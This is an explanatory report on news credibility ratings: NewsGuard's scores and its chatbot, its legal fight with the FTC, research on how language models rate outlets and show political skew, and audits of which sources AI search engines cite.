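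A month later the company launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which answers questions about the news using only about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard considers reliable. NewsGuard (2026) describes these as a "big tent" that includes newspapers, opinion sites from the left and right, single-author newsletters, local governments and hospitals. The chatbot also follows 41 editorial safeguards, including rules to cite a source for every fact and to report all sides, and it draws on a catalog of false claims that NewsGuard's journalists have debunked. Early partners include *The Atlantic*, the libertarian magazine *Reason* and the fact-checking site Snopes. NewsGuard promotes the product partly with its own audits of how often other chatbots repeat false claims.

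Excluding an outlet from NewsGuard AI matters more than giving it a low score in the browser extension. A user of the extension can read the score for TASS and open the page anyway, but a user of NewsGuard AI won't see an excluded outlet's article among the sources. The announcement does not give the minimum score. If it is 60, a half-point difference near that threshold could decide whether an outlet's reporting appears at all.

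The rating would also decide whether the outlet gets paid. NewsGuard charges $6 a month for the chatbot and promises to split revenue equally with the publishers the chatbot cites. Some partners will also receive half of the subscription fees from readers they bring in. NewsGuard therefore now rates its own business partners, and a low rating for one of them could cost both sides money.

### China Daily and Newsmax

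The Free Beacon's June 2026 article is about what could happen if AI developers did train on the ratings. China Daily, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department, has a score of 44.5. So does the state broadcaster China Global Television Network, which NewsGuard calls a mouthpiece of the party. The conservative American outlet Newsmax has 20, The Federalist 17.5 and One America News Network 22.5. The Daily Wire, another conservative site, is only 5 points ahead of the Chinese outlets.

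Most of the gap between China Daily's score and Newsmax's comes from the criterion on false content, which China Daily passed, earning 22 points, and Newsmax failed. On the other eight criteria combined, China Daily has 22.5 points and Newsmax has 20.

The weights also show that both outlets failed the responsible-reporting criterion, because no combination that includes its 18 points adds up to either score. Newsmax would have 42 points if it had also met the false-content criterion, and 60 if it had met both, enough to count as credible with exceptions.

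Skibinski said Newsmax published false claims often enough to fail, but China Daily did not. He accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking, since Fox News, the *New York Post* and many other conservative outlets score well above China Daily. TASS's score of 15 is further evidence that NewsGuard is not lenient toward state media in general. NewsGuard also warns in its label for China Daily that the paper generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy.

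But counting false claims is a poor way to measure propaganda. A state newspaper can publish a lot of accurate news about trade and sport and still mislead readers on the subjects its government cares about most. NewsGuard notes in its own label that China Daily has denied the considerable evidence of abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. NewsGuard separates significant claims from trivial slips such as a misspelled name, but Skibinski said it does not rank the significant ones by importance. A denial of mass abuses may therefore count no more than a false claim about a single shooting.

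The evidence standard can also help a censor. NewsGuard calls a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and a government that controls information can keep such evidence from coming out. Skibinski conceded that China Daily may publish false claims that nobody can disprove, but he considers keeping to the standard better than guessing. Gene Hamilton, who runs the conservative group America First Legal, thinks NewsGuard should not rate Chinese outlets at all, because nobody can measure their accuracy.

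Skibinski has the better argument about individual claims, since a rating service that guessed would be open to worse abuse. But putting all outlets on one scale is a problem, because a low rate of proven falsehoods, which is some evidence of accuracy in an open country, may only show how little outsiders can check in a closed one. For outlets in closed countries, NewsGuard could display a separate warning instead of a number, much as it already does for satire sites.

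Newsmax's failure also involves judgment. In its latest review of Newsmax, NewsGuard counted a claim from an interview about Renée Good, whom an immigration agent killed in Minneapolis, as false or misleading. A public safety consultant had concluded from video that she was driving straight at the agent, but analyses by the *Washington Post* and *New York Times* contradicted him. A critic could call the claim a guest's reading of disputed footage. NewsGuard's label also cites claims about health, US politics and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, so the verdict does not depend on this interview alone.

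How much the comparison matters for AI depends on how a developer uses the scores. With a cut-off of 60, China Daily and Newsmax are treated the same because both score below it. If a search system multiplied each page's relevance by its outlet's score, a Newsmax page would have to be more than 2.2 times as relevant as a China Daily page to rank above it. The Free Beacon's warning is therefore strongest for systems that use the raw score. But the article found no AI company that uses the ratings of American outlets in either of these ways.

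### The Federal Trade Commission's demand

American officials began to press companies about NewsGuard before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. He accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" and asked how the companies relied on it, saying their answers would inform the agency's work on free speech, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a database of incidents involving journalists. NewsGuard (2024) replied that it blocks nothing and gives readers more information.

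That reply is right about readers who see a score and decide what to do, but less complete about advertising. An average automated ad campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many for an agency to judge one by one, and a low score can cost a site money without any reader seeing the score. The same month, Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of having led "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. Trump made him the agency's chairman in January 2025.

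On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered the company's records since 2018, including its ratings, methods, finances and customers. NewsGuard handed over about 41,000 pages. The company says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from services to advertisers.

The FTC was also reviewing a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, which would create the world's largest buyer of advertising. A draft settlement in June 2025 barred the merged company from directing advertisers' money based on a publisher's political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax complained that this would still allow Omnicom to use NewsGuard, and sent the FTC a 14-page letter asking for a broader ban.

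In September, the FTC issued a final order with new wording that covers services that assess "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". The FTC attributed the change to public comments. According to NewsGuard, only Newsmax and groups that Newsmax funds had asked for it. The new wording describes NewsGuard much more closely than the old wording did, and it treats a judgment about the accuracy of reporting as a viewpoint.

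NewsGuard calls the merger condition a government blacklist and says one longtime client cited "recent developments" in deciding not to renew its contract. The company sued the FTC on February 6, 2026. FIRE (2026), the free-speech organization that represents NewsGuard, claims that the agency retaliated against the company for its perceived views, made an unjustified and overly burdensome demand for records, and unlawfully targeted its speech through the merger condition.

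In March, the FTC refused NewsGuard's separate request to cancel the demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson described an antitrust investigation into whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold ads. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients with outstanding demands, and the others had not published the same ratings. Ferguson argued that the investigation's breadth refuted the charge of retaliation, that his public remarks had only stated enforcement priorities, and that NewsGuard had not changed anything it published because of the investigation.

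An agreement among competitors to boycott a publisher could break antitrust law, even if the ratings behind it were sound. The number of recipients is weaker evidence than Ferguson suggests, because an agency can retaliate against several organizations at once. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, was another recipient. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters after concluding that the agency would probably not have issued it if it hadn't wanted to retaliate. The FTC appealed, then settled in May 2026. Mondaq's *FTC settles with watchdog journalism non profit Media Matters for America* reports that the FTC withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a similar one.

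By then the FTC had dropped its demand to NewsGuard as well. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agency did so because three other large advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had agreed in a settlement not to collude in using rating firms to control how they buy ads. The R Street Institute welcomed the withdrawal in *A First Amendment Win* but noted that the Omnicom condition and the similar limits on the other three companies remained in force.

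The FTC and NewsGuard disagree about how far these limits go. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* quotes the FTC as calling the new conditions "materially identical" to those for Omnicom. By the FTC's description, they stop an agency from using such ratings to direct a client's money unless the client explicitly asks, so an advertiser can still request NewsGuard. In its complaint, NewsGuard describes the Omnicom order as a ban on using its ratings at all, and it told the court that the new settlement made its losses worse.

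In April 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to suspend the FTC's measures while the case continued. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later victory in court could not repair. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, but it appealed immediately. NewsGuard asked in May for a faster schedule, as Perlman (2026) reported in *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*.

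The appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 6, 2026. The judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported. No ruling had been reported by early December.

None of these orders stops an AI company from licensing the ratings. But the FTC spent months asking NewsGuard to identify its customers, and Carr's letter went to companies that build AI systems. A developer would therefore have reason to worry that using the scores would attract regulators' attention.

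The courts are also unlikely to settle whether the ratings are biased. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023, and a federal court in New York dismissed the case in 2025 because it considered the ratings protected editorial opinion. NewsGuard relies on the same principle against the FTC, arguing that the government could not punish it for its ratings even if they favored one side.

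## Language models that rate news outlets

A developer who doesn't want to license NewsGuard's scores can use a language model to rate outlets instead. This is cheap, and the model can rate sites that no journalist has reviewed. Models flag most of the outlets that rating services consider unreliable. They also flag some that the services consider reliable, and in tests so far they have done this more often to outlets on the right.

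### Six models and 2,286 homepages

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the homepages of English-language news outlets. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The researchers reduced each homepage to its text, mostly headlines and short descriptions, and showed the models one outlet at a time.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the full instructions. The model had to call the outlet "reliable" or "unreliable" and judge it "solely on the contents of the webpage", but the instructions did not define reliability. The model also had to state the outlet's political leaning and list keywords that explained its rating.

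The six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the reliable outlets and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%, substantially more than the other four models. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard checks, such as how an outlet corrects mistakes.

These two models may also have had a stricter standard. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 916 of the same outlets, and the models' agreement with its "high" and "low" credibility ratings was often above 90%. But GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%.

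Wrongly rejecting reliable outlets matters more when most outlets are reliable. Suppose a search finds 1,000 outlets, of which 100 are unreliable. If a model rejected all 100 but also rejected 35% of the other 900, it would reject 415 outlets, and 315 of those, about three-quarters, would be reliable.

To compare errors by political leaning, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 40 outlets for each combination of NewsGuard's reliability rating and political label. The models mislabeled reliable outlets as unreliable more often when the outlets were right-leaning than when they were left-leaning or centrist. They tended to overestimate the reliability of left-leaning and centrist outlets. The smallest group contained only 40 outlets, so a few unusual sites could have affected its result.

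### The reasons the models gave

Each model listed three kinds of keywords: reasons for its rating, words from the homepage that determined the rating, and words that summarized the page. For unreliable outlets, common reasons were "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias", and common homepage words were "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords for reliable outlets were about neutrality, transparency and local news.

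Loru and colleagues gave each keyword a political leaning by averaging the leanings the models had assigned to the outlets it described. Right-leaning keywords appeared mostly with unreliable outlets. The summary keywords differed much less between reliable and unreliable outlets, which suggests that the two groups cover similar subjects but present them differently.

The keywords are weak evidence of what caused a rating. Each model had to give its rating before its keywords, so it could have chosen the keywords to justify the rating. Some keywords may also point to real faults, since a site that treats the "deep state" as established fact may well be unreliable. A better test would be to change one word on a homepage and check whether the rating changes.

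The models also did well without seeing a homepage. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed outlets and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. When they gave the models only web addresses, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models' ratings may therefore depend largely on what they learned about the outlets in training rather than on the pages themselves.

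### People following the same steps

Loru and colleagues then had both people and AI agents choose and rank five of six criteria, look at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and decide whether the outlet was reliable. The agents, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated 27 Italian outlets. The 50 people were Italian adults with no special expertise, and each rated six outlets in a session of about 15 to 20 minutes.

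The agents rejected every unreliable outlet, but also many reliable ones. People's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that people considered reliable.

The agents and the people both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked disclosure of an outlet's owner among their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The agents' preferences are closer to those of rating services such as NewsGuard, which gives points for disclosing the owner but none for good grammar.

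According to Loru and colleagues, people probably judge accuracy by understanding and analyzing what they read, whereas models rely on associations between words. They call the risk "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible answers replace verification. But the experiment recorded which criteria people chose, not how they reasoned, and people's verdicts matched NewsGuard's about as often as chance would predict. Comparing the agents with NewsGuard's own analysts would better show what is lost when a model replaces an expert.

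### Ratings under a political identity

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only a website's address and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. In an early test, ChatGPT's scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.54, according to *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025).

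Yang and Menczer later expanded the study to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and 7,523 websites. They compared the models' ratings with Hause Lin's combined expert ratings, which include NewsGuard's. The average correlation was 0.50 between the models and the experts, and 0.79 among the models themselves.

Among models from the same company, larger ones declined to rate a site more often, while smaller ones made more obvious mistakes. Five of the nine models confused the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, aldf.com, with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

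For 2,683 of the sites, the researchers had a measure of political leaning based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Left-leaning sites in the collection had higher expert ratings, so the researchers subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating. After this adjustment, seven of the nine models favored left-leaning sites. GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant bias, although the paper's abstract attributes a liberal bias to all nine.

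The models' ignorance about many outlets is unlikely to explain this result. Suppose a model knew nothing and rated every site 0.6, while experts gave left-leaning sites an average of 0.8 and right-leaning sites 0.5. The model would underrate left-leaning sites by 0.2 and overrate right-leaning ones by 0.1, so it would seem to favor the right. But for most models, Yang and Menczer report only how statistically clear the bias is, not how large it is.

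They also told the models to identify as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. As Republicans, all nine models favored right-leaning sites. As Democrats, all except o1-mini favored left-leaning ones. As Independents, five showed no significant bias and four still favored the left, though less than they did as Democrats.

Every model's ratings agreed more with the experts' ratings when the model was assigned an Independent identity than when it was assigned none. Averaging the ratings from all three identities worked about as well. A developer could use either method to reduce the bias, but one sentence in the instructions could also tilt the ratings toward a party, much as the personas in Civelli and colleagues' experiment changed what models labeled hateful.

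Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked whose opinions the models' ratings resemble. They tested Llama 3.3, Mixtral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 27 American and 20 German outlets. The table shows the correlations for the American outlets:

| Credibility ratings from | Media Bias/Fact Check | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
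| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.72 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', but so were Media Bias/Fact Check's. A model that copied Media Bias/Fact Check would therefore seem to side with Democrats even if it had no political preference. The models agreed with the experts much more than in Yang and Menczer's study, though this agreement was measured only on outlets prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys.

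### The same text under different names

An outlet's record is useful information, so a model that considers it isn't necessarily biased. Swapping one outlet's name for another, with everything else unchanged, shows how much the name affects the model's rating.

Khan and colleagues ran such a test on coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same news. For each event, a model had to choose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, while smaller ones chose more evenly. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models chose right-leaning stories that appeared under a left-leaning or centrist name.

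The text seems to matter too, because Khan and colleagues say the names add to a skew against right-leaning stories. Telling the models not to be biased sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a similar effect in models that read screenshots. They placed the names of eight news outlets above the same six articles on uncontroversial subjects and asked the models whether each outlet was a credible news source. Among the four tabloids, which shared a page layout, the main model's odds of answering "yes" ranged from about 4 to 1 in favor for the *Daily Mail* to about 98 to 1 against for the *National Enquirer*.

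The researchers also wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same stories. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. But the question was about the "news source", so a model could reasonably judge the outlet rather than the article.

Prompt wording can change how strong such a preference appears. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes tests of 13 models on conflicting facts attributed to different sources. The source had less effect when the researchers removed references to sources from the instructions and from the facts with no named source.

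### Three explanations for the political gap

Loru and colleagues think models probably reject reliable right-leaning outlets because right-wing language, extremism and misinformation often appear together in training text. They did not test this. The models could instead be imitating existing ratings, or the benchmark could be wrong about some outlets. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause:

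| Explanation | Text without the outlet's name | Name without any text | More accurate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or topics associated with low quality | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
| Imitation of existing ratings | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Depends on which ratings the model copied |
| Errors in the benchmark | Gap can remain | Gap can remain | Gap disappears |

#### Learned associations

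A model that associates political leaning with reliability can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose it has learned that 90% of left-leaning outlets are reliable but only 50% of right-leaning ones are. It is then given an outlet's sensational headline, of a kind twice as common on unreliable sites as on reliable ones. The probability that the outlet is reliable falls from 90% to about 82% if it leans left, and from 50% to about 33% if it leans right. The model accepts the left-leaning outlet and rejects the right-leaning one, which is unequal treatment even if the 90% and 50% figures are correct.

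The keywords suggest that text contributes to the gap, as do Khan and colleagues' results. But Yang and Menczer found a gap when models saw only web addresses, so the words on a page can't be the only cause.

A model that sees only an outlet's web address can often infer the outlet's political leaning, and may associate that leaning with low quality. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) found that GPT-4's political labels for American outlets, based on addresses alone, had a correlation of 0.91 with Media Bias/Fact Check's. Testing models without any page text therefore rules out a reaction to particular words on the page, but not a learned association between right-leaning outlets and low quality.

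#### Imitation of existing ratings

There is some direct evidence that models have learned from rating services. In Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study, 1.8% of gpt-oss-120b's explanations mentioned AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check. Llama's explanations rarely mentioned them and Mixtral's never did, but a model can use a rating without naming its source.

Imitation explains the models' agreement with experts better than it explains the political gap. A model that copied NewsGuard's ratings perfectly would make no errors when measured against them. To produce the gap, a model would have to copy those ratings imperfectly or learn from someone who rates right-leaning outlets more harshly than NewsGuard does.

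Yang and Menczer also found that the models' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another than with the experts' ratings, which suggests that the models share something besides the expert ratings. The researchers suspect that the models summarize descriptions of outlets from similar training text. If so, the models may be repeating outlets' general reputations, which overlap with the expert ratings but don't fully match them.

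Two results fit this better than direct copying. Liao and Cao's main model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks them the other way around. A simple preference for the left would also have put the *Mirror* first, because it supports Labour and the *Mail* is conservative. Khan and colleagues found that an outlet's reputation depends on more than how often its name appears with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had high counts in the training collections they checked but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high.

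#### Errors in the benchmark

Language models reject right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable. Conservative critics say NewsGuard is too harsh on the right, but that would not explain the rejections. Outlets that passed an unfairly strict test should be especially reliable, so rejecting them would be a worse error. Bias in NewsGuard's ratings could explain the rejections only if NewsGuard were too lenient toward some right-leaning outlets.

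Random mistakes could also create a gap, however. Suppose there are 1,000 outlets on each side, and 800 on the left and 400 on the right are truly reliable. A benchmark mislabels 5% of each group at random, and a perfect model judges every outlet correctly:

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable outlets labeled reliable | 760 | 380 |
| Unreliable outlets labeled reliable | 10 | 30 |
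| Model's apparent error rate on outlets labeled reliable | 1.3% | 7.3% |

The perfect model would seem to reject reliable right-leaning outlets more than five times as often as reliable left-leaning ones. It would also seem to overrate left-leaning outlets, since 40 of the 230 labeled unreliable would actually be reliable. Loru and colleagues found errors in the same two directions.

The benchmark may also be less certain for right-leaning outlets. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) found that experts agreed less with one another about articles from right-leaning publications than about those from left-leaning ones.

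Random mistakes in the benchmark of this size would explain only a small part of the 32% and 35% error rates on all reliable outlets. They also can't explain why changing an outlet's name changes a model's choice, because that experiment needs no benchmark. The evidence best fits the explanation that models have learned to link an outlet's name or leaning with a reputation, with some effect from the text and probably some from benchmark errors. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show how much each factor contributes.

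### Rating articles without the outlet's name

Hiding an outlet's name and rating its articles can limit the effect of its reputation. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) did this for 300 outlets and 25,141 articles. Llama 3.3 checked each article against Google search results and looked for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. A simple classifier then turned the results into outlet ratings.

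The system gave recent articles more weight by dividing each article's weight by one plus the number of years between it and the outlet's latest article. An article from two years earlier therefore counted a third as much as the latest one. With these weights, the system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting 95% of the time, compared with 90% without them. A method that relied more on models' existing information about outlets reached 85%, and most of its errors were on 30 new sites.

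The classifier learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so it can reproduce that service's mistakes. The system also treats political bias as a sign of low credibility, which could penalize an outlet that is slanted but accurate. For the bias analysis, Eldifrawi and colleagues grouped left and right together because they wanted to know only whether an outlet was biased.

Researchers could use the same articles to help separate the explanations for the political gap. They could have models rate each article with the real outlet's name, with another outlet's name and with no name, then compare the results with ratings from experts who aren't told the outlet.

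## What AI search engines cite

Audits of AI search engines count the sources the engines cite when they answer questions. In two of the three large audits, the cited sources lean left on average. In the third, which compares Google's AI answers with its ordinary search results, the AI answers cite fewer left-leaning sources.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzes the news citations in 24,069 conversations from a website where people see two AI systems' answers to the same question and pick the better one. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and involve 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, an AI search company. Of the 366,087 citations in these conversations, 9% are to news outlets.

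Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to ordinary Google and Bing. Most of the queries were terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025, or questions related to them. Another 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. The companies have since replaced most of the models in both audits.

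*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compares the links in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, with the ordinary results for the same queries. The study ran 11,372 real queries in seven countries in 2024 and in 243 countries in 2025, for 2.8 million searches in all.

### A few big outlets and many small websites

OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few news outlets. Yang found that Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3%, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

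Researchers also measure concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every cited website gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few websites get nearly all of them. The index can mislead because it can rise when an engine cites more websites. Suppose one engine cites ten websites ten times each, so its index is 0. Another cites the same ten websites nine times each and ten more websites once each. The second engine cites twice as many websites, but its index is 0.4. Similarly, Perplexity's models had a higher index (0.77) than Google's models (0.69), although the top 20 outlets for Perplexity's models got a smaller share of citations. Perplexity's models cited 1,430 news outlets, many only once or twice, while Google's models cited 881.

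Across all kinds of websites, Zhang and colleagues found that the AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly than Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary search results. The difference in concentration was clearest for Gemini and Grok, which gave no links in 38% and 82% of their answers, respectively. Of all the websites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers. Someone who switches to AI search will therefore see fewer sources per question, but many that ordinary search would not have shown.

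Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews link to the 1,000 most visited websites more often than ordinary results do, and to obscure websites less often. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, most AI engines linked to less visited websites than Google did. The median website in Google's results ranked 746th by traffic, compared with 713th for ChatGPT and 3,912th for Microsoft's Copilot. The effect of AI search on small publishers therefore depends on which company's system people use.

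News is also a small part of what these systems cite, even on serious subjects. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited websites, few of which were news outlets, received 23.8% of all citations, and a third of those went to government websites.

### How reliable the cited sources are

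AI search engines mostly cite news outlets with good ratings. Yang used Hause Lin's combined expert ratings and found that high-quality outlets made up 96.2% of citations to rated news outlets for OpenAI's models, 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. About a fifth of all news citations went to outlets with no rating.

Zhang and colleagues scored sources using Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings, converted to a scale from −10 to 10. Ordinary Bing had the highest average and Gemini the lowest, but both results depend on how the service rated a few websites. Bing's average was high partly because 28% of its rated sources were links to bing.com, which scores 6.3. Wikipedia scores −0.9 and made up 41% of Gemini's citations. If Wikipedia scored the same as bing.com, Gemini's average would be about 3 points higher.

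Aral and colleagues report that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary Google results did. They counted outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated "medium" or "low" as low-credibility, so the category includes outlets that are merely inconsistent. Only about a fifth of the links had a rating. With millions of searches, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

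Ratings of outlets also don't show whether a person or an AI wrote a page. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 of the cited pages through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-generated text, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% among pages cited by Copilot and 7.3% among those cited by ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of a sample of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. AI-generated pages can be accurate, but a search engine that cites one may repeat another model's mistakes, and the link makes them look as if someone had checked them.

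### Left and right in the citations

To measure political leaning, Yang used a scale from −1 to 1 that shows whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter. He counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and outlets above 0.33 as right-leaning:

| Models | Citations to left-leaning outlets | Citations to right-leaning outlets | Left-leaning citations per right-leaning one |
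|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 48 |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 33 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 20 |

The remaining citations, roughly three-quarters or more in each case, went to outlets near the center.

All eight engines in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, including ordinary Google and Bing, had a left-leaning average on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale from −10 to 10. Gemini cited websites below −5, which the researchers call far left, 6.4% of the time. They describe Grok as the least neutral engine because only 16% of its answers had sources that averaged exactly 0. This test is very strict, since an average of 0.1 fails it, and it doesn't show which way the other answers leaned.

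Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary Google results, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They used the same ratings service as Zhang's team.

### Why a left-leaning average doesn't prove a biased ranking

This unequal outcome could arise because the engine favors left-leaning outlets. An engine that ignored politics could also produce it, because of what people ask, which outlets have relevant pages that the engine can read, or where the rating scale puts the center.

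Yang tested whether the questions explained the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning citations. In 9,098 answers to English questions, he adjusted for each question's topic, purpose and wording, the user's country and other features. The gap remained, with a baseline of 18.5% left-leaning citations and 2.5% right-leaning ones. He concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the AI systems. The result is good evidence that the mix of questions was not the main cause, at least on a website where most questions weren't about politics. But he didn't adjust for the pages available to answer the questions, so we can't tell whether the systems favored left-leaning pages or had more of them to choose from. Yang says that an outside study can't pinpoint the cause.

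What AI search engines can cite depends partly on which outlets allow AI crawlers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news websites block these crawlers more often than websites with misinformation do. This should lower the quality of the sources AI search engines cite. It could also make citations less left-leaning, because left-leaning outlets tend to have higher reliability ratings and so may be more likely to block crawlers.

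Licensing deals give an AI company access to particular publishers. OpenAI had signed deals with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time* and *The Atlantic* before the period Yang studied, and all five were among the ten news outlets its models cited most. But OpenAI also had a deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, and neither paper was in the top 20. Yang did not test whether deals affect citations.

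A politically neutral ranking rule can still favor one side in its citations, and the size of the imbalance depends partly on which pages are available. Suppose 60 pages from left-leaning outlets and 40 from right-leaning ones could answer a question. A reliability threshold keeps 80% of the left-leaning pages and 50% of the right-leaning ones, leaving 48 and 20. An engine that picked from these at random would cite, on average, 2.4 left-leaning pages for each right-leaning one. If the publishers of half of the 48 and a quarter of the 20 blocked the engine's crawler, 24 and 15 would remain, and the same ranking rule would give a ratio of 1.6. Whether the threshold is fair depends on whether the reliability ratings are fair.

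The ratios in Yang's data are much higher, between 20 and 48, but his cut-offs can make a modest tilt look extreme. If the cited outlets' scores followed a bell curve with an average of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 18% of citations would go to left-leaning outlets and 0.8% to right-leaning ones. The ratio would be 22 to 1, although the average outlet would be well within the center range.

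What counts as left-leaning also depends on the scale. Yang's scale puts the *New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* in the center. Its left-leaning group includes the Spanish and French newspapers *El País* and *Le Monde*, the Russian business site RBC, and Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes. *El País*, *Le Monde* and RBC account for more than a quarter of the left-leaning citations from OpenAI's models. An American conservative might say that the table understates the tilt because it treats CNN as centrist, while someone else could equally say that it overstates the tilt because citing a Madrid newspaper has little to do with American politics.

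Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets by their content rather than by their readers. Positions on economic policy and social values each count for 35% of its political score, and balance in news reports and in editorials for 15% each, according to Aral and colleagues. One-sidedness also makes up 10% of its score for factual reporting, so an accurate but slanted outlet loses points there too. People who think these ratings are unfair to the right have no reason to trust percentages that researchers calculate from them.

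This objection applies less to comparisons between engines. If a rating service placed every outlet 2 points too far left, every engine's average would move by 2 points and the differences between engines would stay the same. Google and Bing also lean left, which suggests that much of the lean comes from something AI search shares with ordinary search, such as the available pages, the ranking methods or the rating scale. But ordinary search isn't a neutral standard, so AI Overviews might be correcting a left-leaning bias in Google's ordinary results, or they might be favoring the right and center.

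The best evidence of bias in the choice itself still comes from experiments that swap outlets' names on the same text. Khan and colleagues ran one such experiment and found that models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. This preference probably contributes to the citations in these audits, but how much is unknown because the models chose between articles that researchers gave them and did not run live searches.

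### Campaign sites that look like local news

Ratings work best for established outlets. Partisan websites that imitate local newspapers are often too new or too small to have a rating. Two tests checked for these websites in the months before the November 2026 midterm elections.

NewsGuard's analysts published the larger test in *Politico* on September 25. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. A site's name may reveal little about its politics. The Alaska Navigator, for example, belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group.

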